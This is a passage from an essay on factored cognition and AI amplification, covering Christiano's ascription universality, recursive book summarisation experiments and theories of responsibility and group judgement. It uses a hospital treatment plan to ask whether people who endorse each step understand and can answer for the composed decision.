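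A commenter on Saunders's post objected that this works only when people can put the relevant differences into words. Most people can reliably tell apart two friends who look alike, but may be unable to explain how, so they couldn't reduce the judgement to claims about lines and pixels.

Translation raises the same problem. Someone who learned French from examples may have to read a whole sentence to translate it well, because they can inspect what they know only by using it. Christiano proposed dividing such tasks anyway and accepting the loss. After enough rounds, the overseer may no longer know any French and can only recommend a dictionary. He hoped that the system could make up for this by learning when and how to consult outside sources, including human translators.

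### A table in place of the people

If an overseer can receive only a fixed set of messages, someone can record the overseer's response to each one in advance. Saunders points out that the resulting lookup table could replace the overseer. Anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do a task should therefore doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

The table could be small enough for people to write. At 30 seconds per entry, a little over 400 people could fill in 10⁸ entries in a year of full-time work. The argument doesn't depend on the exact number, and it applies in principle to high-bandwidth overseers too, since they can also read only finitely many texts. But a person can read perhaps 3,000 words in 15 minutes. At six choices per word, the number of possible texts of that length has more than 2,000 digits, so nobody could write a table that covers them all.

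If such a tree worked out a treatment plan, no member's understanding at the time could explain its success, because a table would have given the same responses. The people who filled in the table understood their entries, and their knowledge is part of why the system works, but none of them knew which entries the system would later use or in what order. The same entry, telling the system to ask when a certain event happened, might be used for a question about the Great Depression or one about the Spanish flu. Any understanding of the plan would have to lie in the whole pattern of lookups, which is where the understanding of Chinese lies according to the systems reply.

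Searle would say that the system has no understanding. The people who wrote the table knew what their words meant, unlike the man in Searle's Chinese room, but this is weaker evidence of understanding in the system than it seems, because Searle could grant that someone who knew Chinese wrote the man's rulebook.

Christiano did not object to describing the system this way. He suggested the table might be a "core" for reasoning, which could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour if a system used it enough times. He gave about even odds that amplification, if it works well, would use an explicit core that people understand rather than a messy one learned from human responses. An explicit core would give people some understanding of how the system reasons in general. But they might know the core as well as the rule for moving disks in the Towers of Hanoi and still not see why it produced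 a particular result.

Saunders's readers disagreed about how intelligible such reasoning would be. One first expected explicit reasoning in small pieces to be easier to predict than human intuition. After more thought, this reader expected the tasks to be so tiny that they would need enormous amounts of structure, including theories that people would find nearly incomprehensible even after a very long explanation.

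### A definition of knowing at least as much

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano proposed a more exact formulation of whether a tree could understand everything worth understanding. He asked there whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. He called the property he wanted ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system is ascription universal if it is better informed than any computation somewhat simpler than itself.

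We can find out what the system believes by asking it, but if a computation doesn't answer questions, we have to interpret what it does. For example, a chess program's moves may imply that it believes black will win a certain line of play if it is trying to win, but the same moves imply beliefs about what people do if it is trying to look like a human player. Christiano required the system to be better informed than the computation under every reasonable interpretation, though he didn't formally define "reasonable".

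He couldn't define "better informed" as being more accurate about everything, because even someone who learns a new fact will sometimes revise a particular estimate in the wrong direction. He used a condition called dominance:

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- E gives the expectations of an evaluator, the person who is comparing the two sets of beliefs.
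- E₁ gives the expectations of the question-answering system.
- E₂ gives the expectations that some reasonable reading attributes to the computation.
- X is any quantity that stays within fixed limits, such as a patient's blood pressure.
- Φ(E₁, E₂) is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, simple enough to state using finitely many of their estimates.
- The vertical bar means "given that the evaluator has learned".

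Whatever the evaluator learns about the two sets of beliefs, their best estimate of X equals their best estimate of the answer the system would give about X.

Let X be 1 if the patient with ten medicines bleeds within a month and 0 if he doesn't, so the expectation of X is the probability that he bleeds. The doctor, who is the evaluator, learns that a tree of people puts this probability at 10%, while a neural network trained on hospital records puts it at 40%. If she still expects 10%, the condition holds in this case. If the network's estimate moves her to 20%, the condition fails. She then thinks the estimate reflects something the tree missed, perhaps that patients who take the third and sixth medicines together tend to bleed.

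No fixed system can dominate every computation, since there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore considered a family of systems, A[·], in which A[C] has enough resources to deal with computation C and may be allowed to inspect it. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. He was mainly interested in cases where A[C] needs to be only slightly more powerful than C.

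### How a tree might catch up with a computation

One of Christiano's cases shows how a tree could meet this standard. A computation searches for a program that correctly answers old questions, then uses it on new ones. The program it finds works by deduction, from rules such as those of poker and the rule that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. If HCH, the idealised tree of people, can see the old questions and the program, it can proceed as follows:

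1. It follows the deductions and works out how probable the old answers would be if the rules were true.
2. It uses Bayes' theorem to raise its confidence in rules that make those answers probable.
3. It applies the rules to the new question and reaches the program's conclusions itself.

If the tree initially gives the rule about Bob's eyes a 1% chance, and each of ten past hands is independently twice as probable if the rule is true as if it is false, the odds move from 99 to 1 against the rule to about 10 to 1 in favour (2¹⁰ ÷ 99). The tree then rates the rule as probably true, based on evidence that anyone can state.

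Harder cases involve reasoning that doesn't resemble human thought. Christiano describes a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large grid of numbers according to mathematical constraints. A universal tree would have to work out what the numbers refer to and use the program's record to determine how far to trust them. There may be an argument for why the method works, but finding it could be much harder than finding the method, and a comprehensible version could be much longer. Christiano therefore didn't require the tree to have the argument, and he doubted that every good method has a clear one. So a universal tree might have no explanation for why some of its conclusions are right.

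He was tentatively optimistic that a careful enough reasoner could handle such cases, but called the discussion speculative. He did not prove that HCH or any other system is universal, and he thought the practical versions he listed would need further ideas.

### Universal from whose viewpoint?

Dominance depends on what the evaluator already knows. Suppose the doctor privately picks a number between 1 and 10, and it is 7. A system that can't read her mind should expect 5.5, so the two sides of the equation differ and the system isn't universal from her viewpoint. A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* raised a similar example and suggested changing the condition, but Christiano replied that a similar problem would remain. More realistically, the patient may have told only the doctor about a herbal remedy. A tree could then be universal for a colleague who doesn't know about the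 remedy, but not for the doctor.

Christiano accepted that this limits what universality can establish. Google's engineers might be able to conclude from their own viewpoint that a system serves its users well, while users with different beliefs disagree. He hoped for a better definition that refers to justified belief instead of a particular evaluator, but saw no immediate way to construct one.

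The dependence is a particular problem for low-bandwidth overseers, because limiting what people can read removes some of what they know. A tree of such overseers will fall short when measured against everything an ordinary person knows, including how to translate French. It may pass from the viewpoint of someone with equally limited knowledge, but somebody must then decide whether that viewpoint is good enough. Another commenter thought it sensible to distrust, by default, a viewpoint less informed than one's own. Christiano replied that it should be fairly reassuring if a person who knew little chemistry would expect a system to turn out well, although the system might still cause a disaster that a chemist could have predicted. He regarded the difficulty as a flaw in his definition.

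The AI researcher Adam Shimi, who wrote a guide to universality, interprets it as "universal understanding", which includes understanding how a computation works, why it works and what it will do. He treats Christiano's equation as a partial solution to the open problem of defining such understanding. His interpretation describes the aim well, but the equation is a weaker condition because it only compares estimates. A tree can have better estimates than the stock-market program without having an explanation of why the program's method succeeds.

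### What the tree would know and what the doctor would know

The difference between good estimates and understanding may be smaller than it looks, because X can be almost any quantity. It can be the probability that the patient would bleed if his kidneys got worse, or if the doctor stopped the third medicine. A tree that dominated every relevant computation on such questions should be able to identify what would change the verdict and handle similar patients, which are two of the tests of understanding. On Sliwa's view, that would be strong evidence that the tree, if it can know anything, understands most of the plan. Searle would deny that it understands the plan, however well it answered, but the doctor could use the answers either way.

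None of this gives the members an understanding of the plan. Universality is a property of the whole system, and in a low-bandwidth tree a lookup table could replace even the person at the top. The doctor is in a better position, because she can put questions to the tree from outside. When the daughter asks which medicine to stop first if her father's kidneys get worse, the doctor can pass the question on and will probably get a good answer. The doctor is then like the nurse who learned from the cardiologist why the sixth medicine was in the plan. She knows something true and useful, but may still be unable to work out the answer to the daughter's next question herself.

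The dominance condition requires even less knowledge from her. Her estimate of any quantity must match the answer she expects from the tree, and she could meet this requirement before asking the tree any questions.

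## Understanding the whole through summaries and questions

A doctor who has made all 41 judgements herself is much better able to answer the daughter's questions than one who passes each question to a tree of strangers and depends on them for every answer. Her case best supports premise 3, the claim that whoever understands the steps and the rules for joining them understands the result.

The doctor won't remember all 41 judgements in detail, but people who understand complicated things rarely do. A historian of the First World War remembers an outline of its causes, can expand any part of it, and looks up the date of a telegram when someone asks. If understanding meant having every detail in mind at once, nobody would understand a war or a car engine. On this view, the ten sub-conclusions are the doctor's outline, and the thirty checks are the details she can look up. When the daughter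 asks about one medicine, the doctor reopens its three checks, which she has already understood once. Anyone who says she still doesn't understand the plan has to explain what else she needs.

### Rooms and cubicles

In 1962 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave a general reason why an outline can be enough. He argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that parts within a subsystem affect one another strongly but the subsystems affect one another only weakly. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run the others affect it only through some overall quantity, not their details.

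Simon's example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures soon even out within each room but take much longer to even out between rooms. Suppose differences within a room halve every ten minutes and differences between rooms halve every ten hours. After an hour, an eight-degree difference between two cubicles in the same room has shrunk to an eighth of a degree, while an eight-degree difference between two rooms is still about seven and a half degrees. To predict the next day's temperatures, a person can ignore the cubicles and track one temperature per room.

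Those averages lose almost no information, but that is because of the walls, not skill in summarising. If somebody leaves the doors open, one number per room may no longer be enough. Simon thought people might be largely unable to understand complex systems that lack this layered structure.

### What makes a part a subproblem

In his essays on factored cognition, Rafael Harth tries to distinguish "a subproblem" from "a part of a large problem". A chess player who studies a position for an hour ends up with dozens of impressions that she couldn't write down briefly. But if she evaluates one bishop move, the result may be just that the move is terrible. Harth proposed that a real subproblem has a short solution, where the solution includes everything about the subproblem that matters for the rest of the problem. A good decomposition hides complexity, so whoever combines the results can ignore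 nearly all the work behind them.

Harth's analogy is a 900,000-line program written by three teams. If it divides well, each team needs to know only its own 300,000 lines and two short specifications of how the other parts connect to them. One reader objected that real projects don't divide so neatly, since a team that builds an Android app without looking at the iPhone team's work has to repeat the design. In reply to another reader, Harth acknowledged that people often don't know how to split a topic well until they have thought about it a lot.

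Harth's definition is useful for testing the treatment plan. "Acceptable" is a very short solution, but it is complete only if nothing else about that medicine matters for the other nine. This may be true of the medicine that relieves an itch. An adequate solution for the sixth medicine, the blood thinner, is longer: "acceptable at this dose, provided that nothing slows its removal by the liver and that someone tests the patient's blood every week."

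Another reader doubted that written results could ever be enough, and compared understanding to many small routines that mostly sit idle until something triggers them. A programmer can safely rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac, because seeing a file path brings an exception to mind. Someone who tried an idea last week and saw it fail will speak up when a colleague suggests it at a meeting. The reader likened factored cognition to handing in a report at the meeting and then leaving, so that nobody hears what the person would have said later. Harth had come to similar conclusions, but he didn't think they made the problem unsolvable.

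The comparison shows why it matters whether one person endorses every step or different people do. A pharmacist who approves the blood thinner and then leaves can't object when a cardiologist adds a medicine that slows its removal from the body. The doctor who made all 41 judgements is still there to object. She may think of the liver when the third medicine comes up, even if her notes don't mention it. But this depends on her memory, so it helps with 41 judgements and would hardly help with a million.

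### Novels summarised from summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early large test of how much of a text survives repeated summarising. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, that were far too long for the model to read at once. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary of at most about 300 words remained.

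People supervised the pieces by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two the model had written. They checked each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so a person could correctly approve a summary that repeated a mistake in one of them. This saved a lot of time, since reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

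For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books from 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, but the model's summaries were much worse on average than the human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because they accumulated errors from every level.

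Many summaries read like lists of events. The model often confused characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* left out his presidency. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The model had only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance.

Every chapter summary can be good by its own standard and still leave out one of the book's main themes. For example, resentment between two characters may build up through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Somebody who read all 200 passages in order could still notice the theme, as a single endorser might, but not from the summaries alone.

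### What newer models keep

Models can now read a whole novel at once instead of summarising it in layers, but they still have to choose what to keep. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 classics, both from the full text and from memory. The full text usually led to more complete summaries. But for *Ulysses*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and a few other works, at least one model often did better from memory, which suggests that it used the text poorly. The same two models did most of the judging, and they compared the summaries for completeness, so a summary with invented events could have scored well.

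In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared summaries of 150 novels from Wikipedia and nine models, matching each sentence to the chapters it describes. Wikipedia's plot summaries skipped 22% of chapters on average. GPT 5.4 skipped only 17%, though its summaries were about a fifth longer. Most models gave more space to endings than Wikipedia's editors did, especially when given the full text. That isn't necessarily an error, but it affects what someone who reads only the summary will think the book is about.

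Checking a summary piece by piece has had mixed results. *LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models could tell if summaries of long stretches of novels contained errors. In one method, the model compared short pieces of the summary with short pieces of the novel, and the summary passed only if every piece passed. On texts of about 64,000 tokens, this lowered DeepSeek-v3's accuracy from 68% to 51%, about the same as guessing, probably because small errors in the individual comparisons added up. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 81% to 83%, but that difference is too small to mean much with 100 test cases. A newer DeepSeek model also reached 83% when it was given the whole text at once.

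One compromise keeps the layers but lets whoever combines the summaries consult the source. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) found signs that broader coverage of the source makes the final summary more faithful. Wu and colleagues wanted to let their labelers consult the original book for the same reason, but the models of 2021 couldn't read enough text at once.

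### Finding a face among the pixels

A person can know every part of something and still not understand the whole. *Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2024) models a person who has to decide whether a grid of black and white pixels shows a smiley face. The person knows the colour of every pixel, and so has complete information, but at first has no idea what the picture shows. They can hold only a limited number of facts, *L*, in mind at once, but whatever they conclude from those facts becomes a new fact they can use later.

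The smallest example is a square of four white pixels with *L* = 2. The person combines two pixels into "the left side is white", does the same on the right, and then combines the two sides into "the whole square is white". They need room for at least two facts to learn anything new, and with room for four they would see the answer immediately. A person could recognize a face in the same way, by combining pixels into eyes and a mouth, and then combining those into a face.

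Summaries help a person understand the whole only if they have a compact idea for each stage. For example, someone without a compact idea for "the left side is white" can't hold both sides in mind at once and may never reach the conclusion. They then understand the parts but not the whole, like people with face blindness, who recognise the eyes, nose and mouth but not whose face it is.

*Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026, revised version) opens with Mr Green deciding whether to sell an asset this year or next. Five plain facts about his income, the gain and the tax rules are enough to work out that he will pay $160,000 in total tax if he sells this year and $155,000 if he waits, but hardly anyone could see this just by reading the facts.

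The revised paper also measures difficulty. If a conclusion depends on *s* separate facts, and the person has every concept they could need, the smallest number of thoughts that can reach it is

(s − 1) / (L − 1), rounded up, and at least 1

The reason is that each thought replaces up to *L* facts with one. Mr Green's decision depends on 11 facts, because one of his five contains seven separate figures. If approving the treatment plan depends on its thirty checks, the formula gives these results:

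| Facts a person can combine at once | Thoughts for Mr Green's decision | Thoughts to approve the plan | Thoughts to reject it after a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 29 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Approval depends on every check, but one failed check is enough for a refusal. A doctor who rejects the plan because of an allergy can explain her decision with a single fact, so premise 3 is much easier to defend for refusals than for approvals.

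The formula gives the length of the best route, but Akerlof and colleagues leave open which thoughts occur to a person. Suppose each check leaves the doctor with one fact to remember, and four of these facts together show which medicines depend on the kidneys. Psychologists estimate that people can hold about four to seven items in mind, so a single thought would be enough to combine the four facts. But thirty facts form 27,405 groups of four, and the doctor has no reason to think of this group until somebody mentions kidneys.

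Good concepts can make up for a small capacity. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds. Experts could place about 16 pieces from memory and novices about four, but with randomly placed pieces the experts did no better than the novices. Presumably the experts had remembered familiar formations instead of single pieces. Similarly, a cardiologist who reads "standard heart failure treatment plus a blood thinner" may take in six medicines at once, while the patient's daughter learns very little from the same words.

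People also accept conclusions that merely seem to fit the facts, and the model allows for this. Their first interpretation tends to stick because it influences how they interpret each part, as with the drawing that looks like a duck to some people and a rabbit to others. They can even interpret different parts in ways that can't all be true. Akerlof and colleagues add that people may accept a simple but wrong account over a complicated but correct one. A doctor who starts from "this is a plan for his heart" may take the patient's dizziness for a heart symptom, when the cause is three medicines that each lower his blood pressure. The model shows how such mistakes could happen but not how common they are.

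### When a summary passes on understanding

A summary can give someone an understanding of the whole if the parts interact only weakly, the summary keeps whatever would change the decision, and the person can ask "why" and "what if" questions. Premise 3 includes none of these conditions, but the case for it seems to depend on all of them.

Normally, the ten medicines probably meet the condition about interactions fairly well. Most pairs have little to do with each other, and many of the rest interact through something that the whole body shares. For the three medicines that lower blood pressure, the doctor needs to know only the total fall, which is the kind of overall quantity that Simon described. But when the kidneys get worse, several medicines can build up at the same time, and combinations that were harmless may become harmful, as if the doors between Simon's rooms had been opened.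 The daughter is asking about this situation, in which the doctor's outline is least reliable.

Ten reports of "acceptable" leave out almost everything that would change the verdict. If each report added 20 words on what the medicine is for and what would make it unsuitable, the whole outline would still be only about 200 words. The phrase "while his kidneys filter fast enough" would appear in four of the ten reports, and the doctor would almost certainly notice it.

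Reports are hard to write well because the writer has to know what might matter elsewhere. A pharmacist who checks only the third medicine has no reason to mention its effect on the liver, because he doesn't know about the blood thinner. If each pharmacist listed every known effect, the doctor would get ten long leaflets instead of an outline. A doctor who makes notes for herself has less of this problem, since she knows what else is in the plan and can add details to an earlier note when a later check makes them relevant.

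By asking questions, people can learn to predict answers as well as receive them. If the daughter hears only that four medicines depend on her father's kidneys, she learns one fact. She can then ask what happens if he becomes dehydrated, or why the doctor would stop one medicine before another. Once she can predict some of the answers, she has begun to acquire the ability that Hills considers essential to understanding. A written summary cannot guarantee that she will develop this ability, because its author has to guess which questions she would ask.

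### Looking up the missing detail

A defender of premise 3 can reply that gaps in a summary don't matter if a complete record exists, because the doctor can look up any detail she needs. This is a good reply for small tasks. At two minutes each, she could reread all 41 judgements in 82 minutes.

It is also a good reply for large tasks when the person knows where to look. In Ought's three rounds of amplification, someone at the top can reach any workspace at the bottom by opening three in turn. If the answers at each level show which branch to follow, tracing one known claim to its source takes about six minutes. Reading a million steps at the same speed would take about 33,000 hours.

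However, the person has to know what to ask. In a 40-hour week, someone can open 1,200 of the million workspaces. If ten of the million contain a fact that would change the decision, a person picking at random has about a 1.2% chance of finding even one of them. To do much better, they need a suspicion about where the problem is. The doctor might suspect the liver because she knows pharmacology, but a person who needs the tree because the subject is beyond them will have few such suspicions.

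Another approach is to carry the question through the whole tree. Wu and colleagues gave their model a question about a book and told it, at every step, to answer the question or else summarise whatever was relevant. They judged that the final texts correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Many of the questions seemed to belong to the wrong book, so the figures are rough, but asking early clearly preserved details that a general summary had dropped. However, the model had to go through the entire book again for every question, writing more than 200 summaries each time.

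Faster and cheaper models make this more practical, though somebody still has to think of the question. A very general question, such as what is most likely to make the plan wrong, should bring up problems that one contributor can recognise alone, like a dose close to its safe limit. It is less likely to bring up a problem made of several facts that each look harmless, such as the small signs of resentment in a novel, unless someone sees those facts together. When the daughter asks about her father's kidneys, the doctor can tell from her question which four checks to reopen, but she has no reason to ask whether the third medicine affects how his liver removes the sixth.

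## Who can answer for the composed decision

Premise 4 of the step-by-step argument holds that whoever understands the result can answer for it. By this premise, the doctor can answer for the ten-medicine plan once she has studied it enough to say, without opening the file, which medicine to stop first and why. A doctor sworn to secrecy and a medical student with no duty to explain are exceptions, but the premise excludes both if it covers only people who made the decision and are free to talk about it.

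Disagreement is harder to rule out. A second doctor who reviews the plan may see exactly how the prescriber weighed a lower risk of stroke against a higher risk of bleeding, and still think she weighed them wrongly. He can repeat her reasons to the daughter, but he can't honestly offer them as a justification. To answer for a decision, a person has to agree with it as well as understand it.

The converse of premise 4, that answering for a decision requires understanding it, matters more in practice. People regularly sign off on work they don't fully understand, and anyone who approved the result of a large tree of workers would be doing the same. If the converse is true, they can't answer for what they approve, even though signing implies that they can.

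### Three kinds of responsibility

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a complete theory of moral responsibility needs three separate conceptions. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability their judgement, and accountability their regard for others.

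If the doctor signs the plan unread because she wants to go home, people may conclude that she is careless (attributability), ask why she judged the blood thinner to be worth its risks (answerability), and hold it against her that she cared so little about the patient's safety (accountability). If she had worked hard on the plan and misjudged one risk, people could fairly criticise her judgement, but probably not her character or her regard for the patient.

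Smith's (2012) reply, also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgements about reasons, because others can in principle demand that they justify it. Nobody can sensibly demand that a person justify their height, though someone could ask for an explanation of it.

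Shoemaker and Smith disagree about a man who fears spiders but sincerely says that they aren't dangerous. Shoemaker thinks the man's irrationality reflects on him even though he has no reasons for being irrational. Smith replies that the man is answerable for both the fear and the belief, and that his irrationality consists only of those two attitudes.

Her reply resembles the step-by-step argument, because it derives responsibility for a combination from responsibility for its parts. Her reply works because the same man holds both attitudes. If one man feared spiders and another believed them harmless, neither would be irrational, and we could criticise nobody for the conflict. By the same reasoning, a doctor who made all 41 judgements must answer for a conflict among them even if she never noticed it, while a pharmacist who made only one does not.

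However, people can be open to a demand for justification that they cannot meet. Smith says they need not remember their reasons or have consciously thought about them. The doctor who signed the plan unread still owes the daughter a justification, and the doctor's inability to give one is part of what she did wrong. In this sense of answering for a decision, the converse of premise 4 is false.

The step-by-step argument requires more, because it concludes that the person can give the reasons. *Answerability Without Answers* (2014) defines answering for an action as giving reasons that at least purport to justify it. A doctor who says the blood thinner is meant to lower the patient's blood pressure has given such a reason, but it is wrong. People can therefore answer badly without understanding. To answer well, they need the right reasons, and to handle follow-up questions they usually need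 to understand those reasons too.

*Answerability without reasons* argues that demands of this kind are fundamentally about practical standards, not a person's reasons for acting. On that view, the daughter's complaint about the unread plan would be that a competent prescriber reads what she signs. The doctor could answer that complaint, or fail to, without discussing medicine.

### What at least one person has to grasp

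A driver who causes an accident while too drunk to control the car is still responsible for it, because the responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend this idea to machines that act without direct human control, such as weapons that select their own targets. They propose a tracing condition, under which at least one person involved in designing or using the system must meet two requirements:

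- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and because of their own role.

The hospital's procedure of 41 judgements is a system in much the same sense, especially if AI models carry out the checks. The doctor can endorse every step without meeting the first requirement. She knows a lot about this patient's medicines but may not have noticed that the procedure doesn't check for interactions between them. The person who wrote the list of checks may know this without having seen any patients. The doctor could notice the gap by reading through the thirty checks and asking what is missing. Someone who approves the result of a million workspaces is much less likely to notice a gap like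 this.

When many people endorse the steps, one of them can satisfy the condition for the whole group, but that person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they expect military commanders to make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The group has all the necessary understanding, but no single person does. A hospital could have the same problem if the person who wrote the checks left out interactions because he expected prescribers to look for them, while the prescribers assumed that the checks covered them.

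Designers are partly responsible. A pilot who relies on automatic collision avoidance should find out before the flight whether the system will let him do what he ought to do, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must not make finding out unduly difficult. A factored task would fail that standard if it returned ten reports of "acceptable" without showing its list of checks.

The condition requires someone to understand the system, but not each decision it produces. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain responsibility with a case that shows why this can be enough. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept that others will hold them accountable for the outcome. Nothing about the coin makes heads the right answer, so they can't explain why it is right, but they can still be asked why they tossed a coin. Similarly, a doctor who adopts a tree's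 verdict can answer for adopting it if she knows how reliable the tree is and where it tends to fail. The daughter may well want to know instead why her father takes these ten medicines.

### Many hands

Suppose 41 people approved the plan, and the patient bleeds because the third medicine stopped his liver from clearing the sixth. Political theorists call the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) described it in government, where so many officials contribute to decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He argued that blaming whoever is at the top, or the whole organisation, distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person caused, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

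Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts ignorance as an excuse unless it is deliberate or negligent. Executives can rarely use it, because they should know which kinds of mistake are likely in their organisation. The pharmacist who approved the sixth medicine has a much better claim to this excuse. The dose was right for the patient he read about, and the context limit prevented him from learning about the third medicine. The limit gives each of the 41 contributors a similar excuse, so the natural person to question is whoever imposed it.

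Thompson rejects another common excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If one official can use it, so can all the others, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the result had nobody else been ready to do the same. Amplification with copies of one person makes the excuse unusually accurate, because any other copy would have approved the same dose. Thompson's reply still applies to the copies, but it shows only that each helped to cause the result, and their ignorance may still excuse them.

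He also recommends describing the outcome more precisely. Nobody in the hospital caused "the patient's bleeding" alone, but one person may have decided that the procedure needed no check for interactions. Even so, an organisation can do some harm for which no individual member is to blame. Thompson's remedy is to name overseers in advance who will answer for the organisation's structure and change it when it fails. They need to be independent and to know the organisation well, but these aims conflict because much of that knowledge comes from years of working with the people they oversee.

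Such an overseer could tell the daughter why nobody compared the third medicine with the sixth, and what the hospital has changed since. She would then have someone to hold responsible for the procedure. But the overseer might never have seen her father's plan, and might still be unable to say why it included either medicine.

### A plan that every doctor rejects

A group that votes on each step can also reach a decision that most of its members think is wrong. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate this with a court of three judges. The law makes a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges agree on the law but disagree on the facts:

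| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the court votes on liability, the defendant wins, but the decision contradicts the court's findings on the premises. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, the defendant loses, even though two of the three judges think that ruling is wrong.

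A different voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet three conditions and always produce group judgements that are complete, consistent, and include everything that follows from them. The conditions are that the rule accepts any combination of consistent individual opinions, treats all members alike, and treats all propositions alike.

In the proof for three people, treating members and propositions alike means that the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on how many members support it. "There was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "there were not both" each have two supporters in the table, so the group has to accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it has to accept that there were both, since it must take a position. That implies there was a valid contract, which it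 has rejected.

A factored task avoids inconsistency by having people judge only the steps, while a joining rule produces the verdict without a vote on it. The result can be even stranger than in the court. Suppose three doctors review every medicine in the plan. The first doctor objects only to medicine 2, the second only to medicine 5, and the third only to medicine 8. All ten medicines pass, seven unanimously and three by two votes to one, so the hospital approves the plan. But each doctor thinks the plan contains an unacceptable medicine, so all three would have rejected it.

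If the doctors' mistakes are independent, voting on each check is still more accurate for sound plans than voting on the verdict. With thirty checks and doctors who are right on each check 99% of the time, each doctor alone would approve about 74% of sound plans. A majority vote on the verdict would approve about 83%, and majority votes on the thirty checks would approve about 99%. The 16-point difference comes from sound plans that the hospital approves even though at least two of the three doctors reject them. So a method that makes verdicts more reliable can also leave most of the people who endorse them unable to defend them sincerely.

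List and Pettit observe that groups often have to answer to their own members or to outsiders, so they want judgements that fit together. The hospital could give the daughter a consistent case for the plan, made up of ten majority findings. Any of the three doctors could read it to her, but each would have to add that they disagree with part of it.

The hospital could instead approve a proposition only if it gets more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes, where *k* is the number of propositions. With thirty checks and a verdict, *k* is 31, so any panel of up to 31 people would have to be unanimous. Three doctors with the same reliability would agree on all thirty checks in only about 40% of sound plans, and many of the rest would end without a verdict. The hospital could also give one doctor the final say and treat the others' opinions as advice. It would no longer treat the members equally, but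 the daughter could then speak to somebody who accepts both the conclusion and the reasons for it.

### Relying on people who know more

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that it is normal, and often responsible, to rely on reasons that others have and you lack, although lacking them has so far seemed to count against a prescriber. A person can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, without having the expert's reasons or even being able to understand them. People who insisted on judging everything for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

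Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors about short-lived "charmed" particles. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The team then split into five groups to analyse the data, measuring 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles. No one could have done it all alone, and many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a particular number in the article. Hardwig concludes that either individuals can know things for which they lack the evidence, or only the community knows them and its members should say "we know" instead of "I know".

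Hardwig claims that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* proposes counting them as evidence. Hardwig had anticipated this objection and thought it made little difference, because the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's whether or not they count as evidence. If the cardiologist was guessing, the prescriber's confidence in her is misplaced, however impressive her record.

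This is a strong defence of relying on a factored task when somebody has done each piece properly. It is reasonable for a prescriber to trust thirty careful pharmacists on thirty doses. But Hardwig adds that a chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. A prescriber who assumes that the pharmacists have ruled out dangerous interactions is relying on a check that nobody did. She also has no expert on the whole plan to defer to, unless the hospital asks someone to study it.

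### What the daughter may demand

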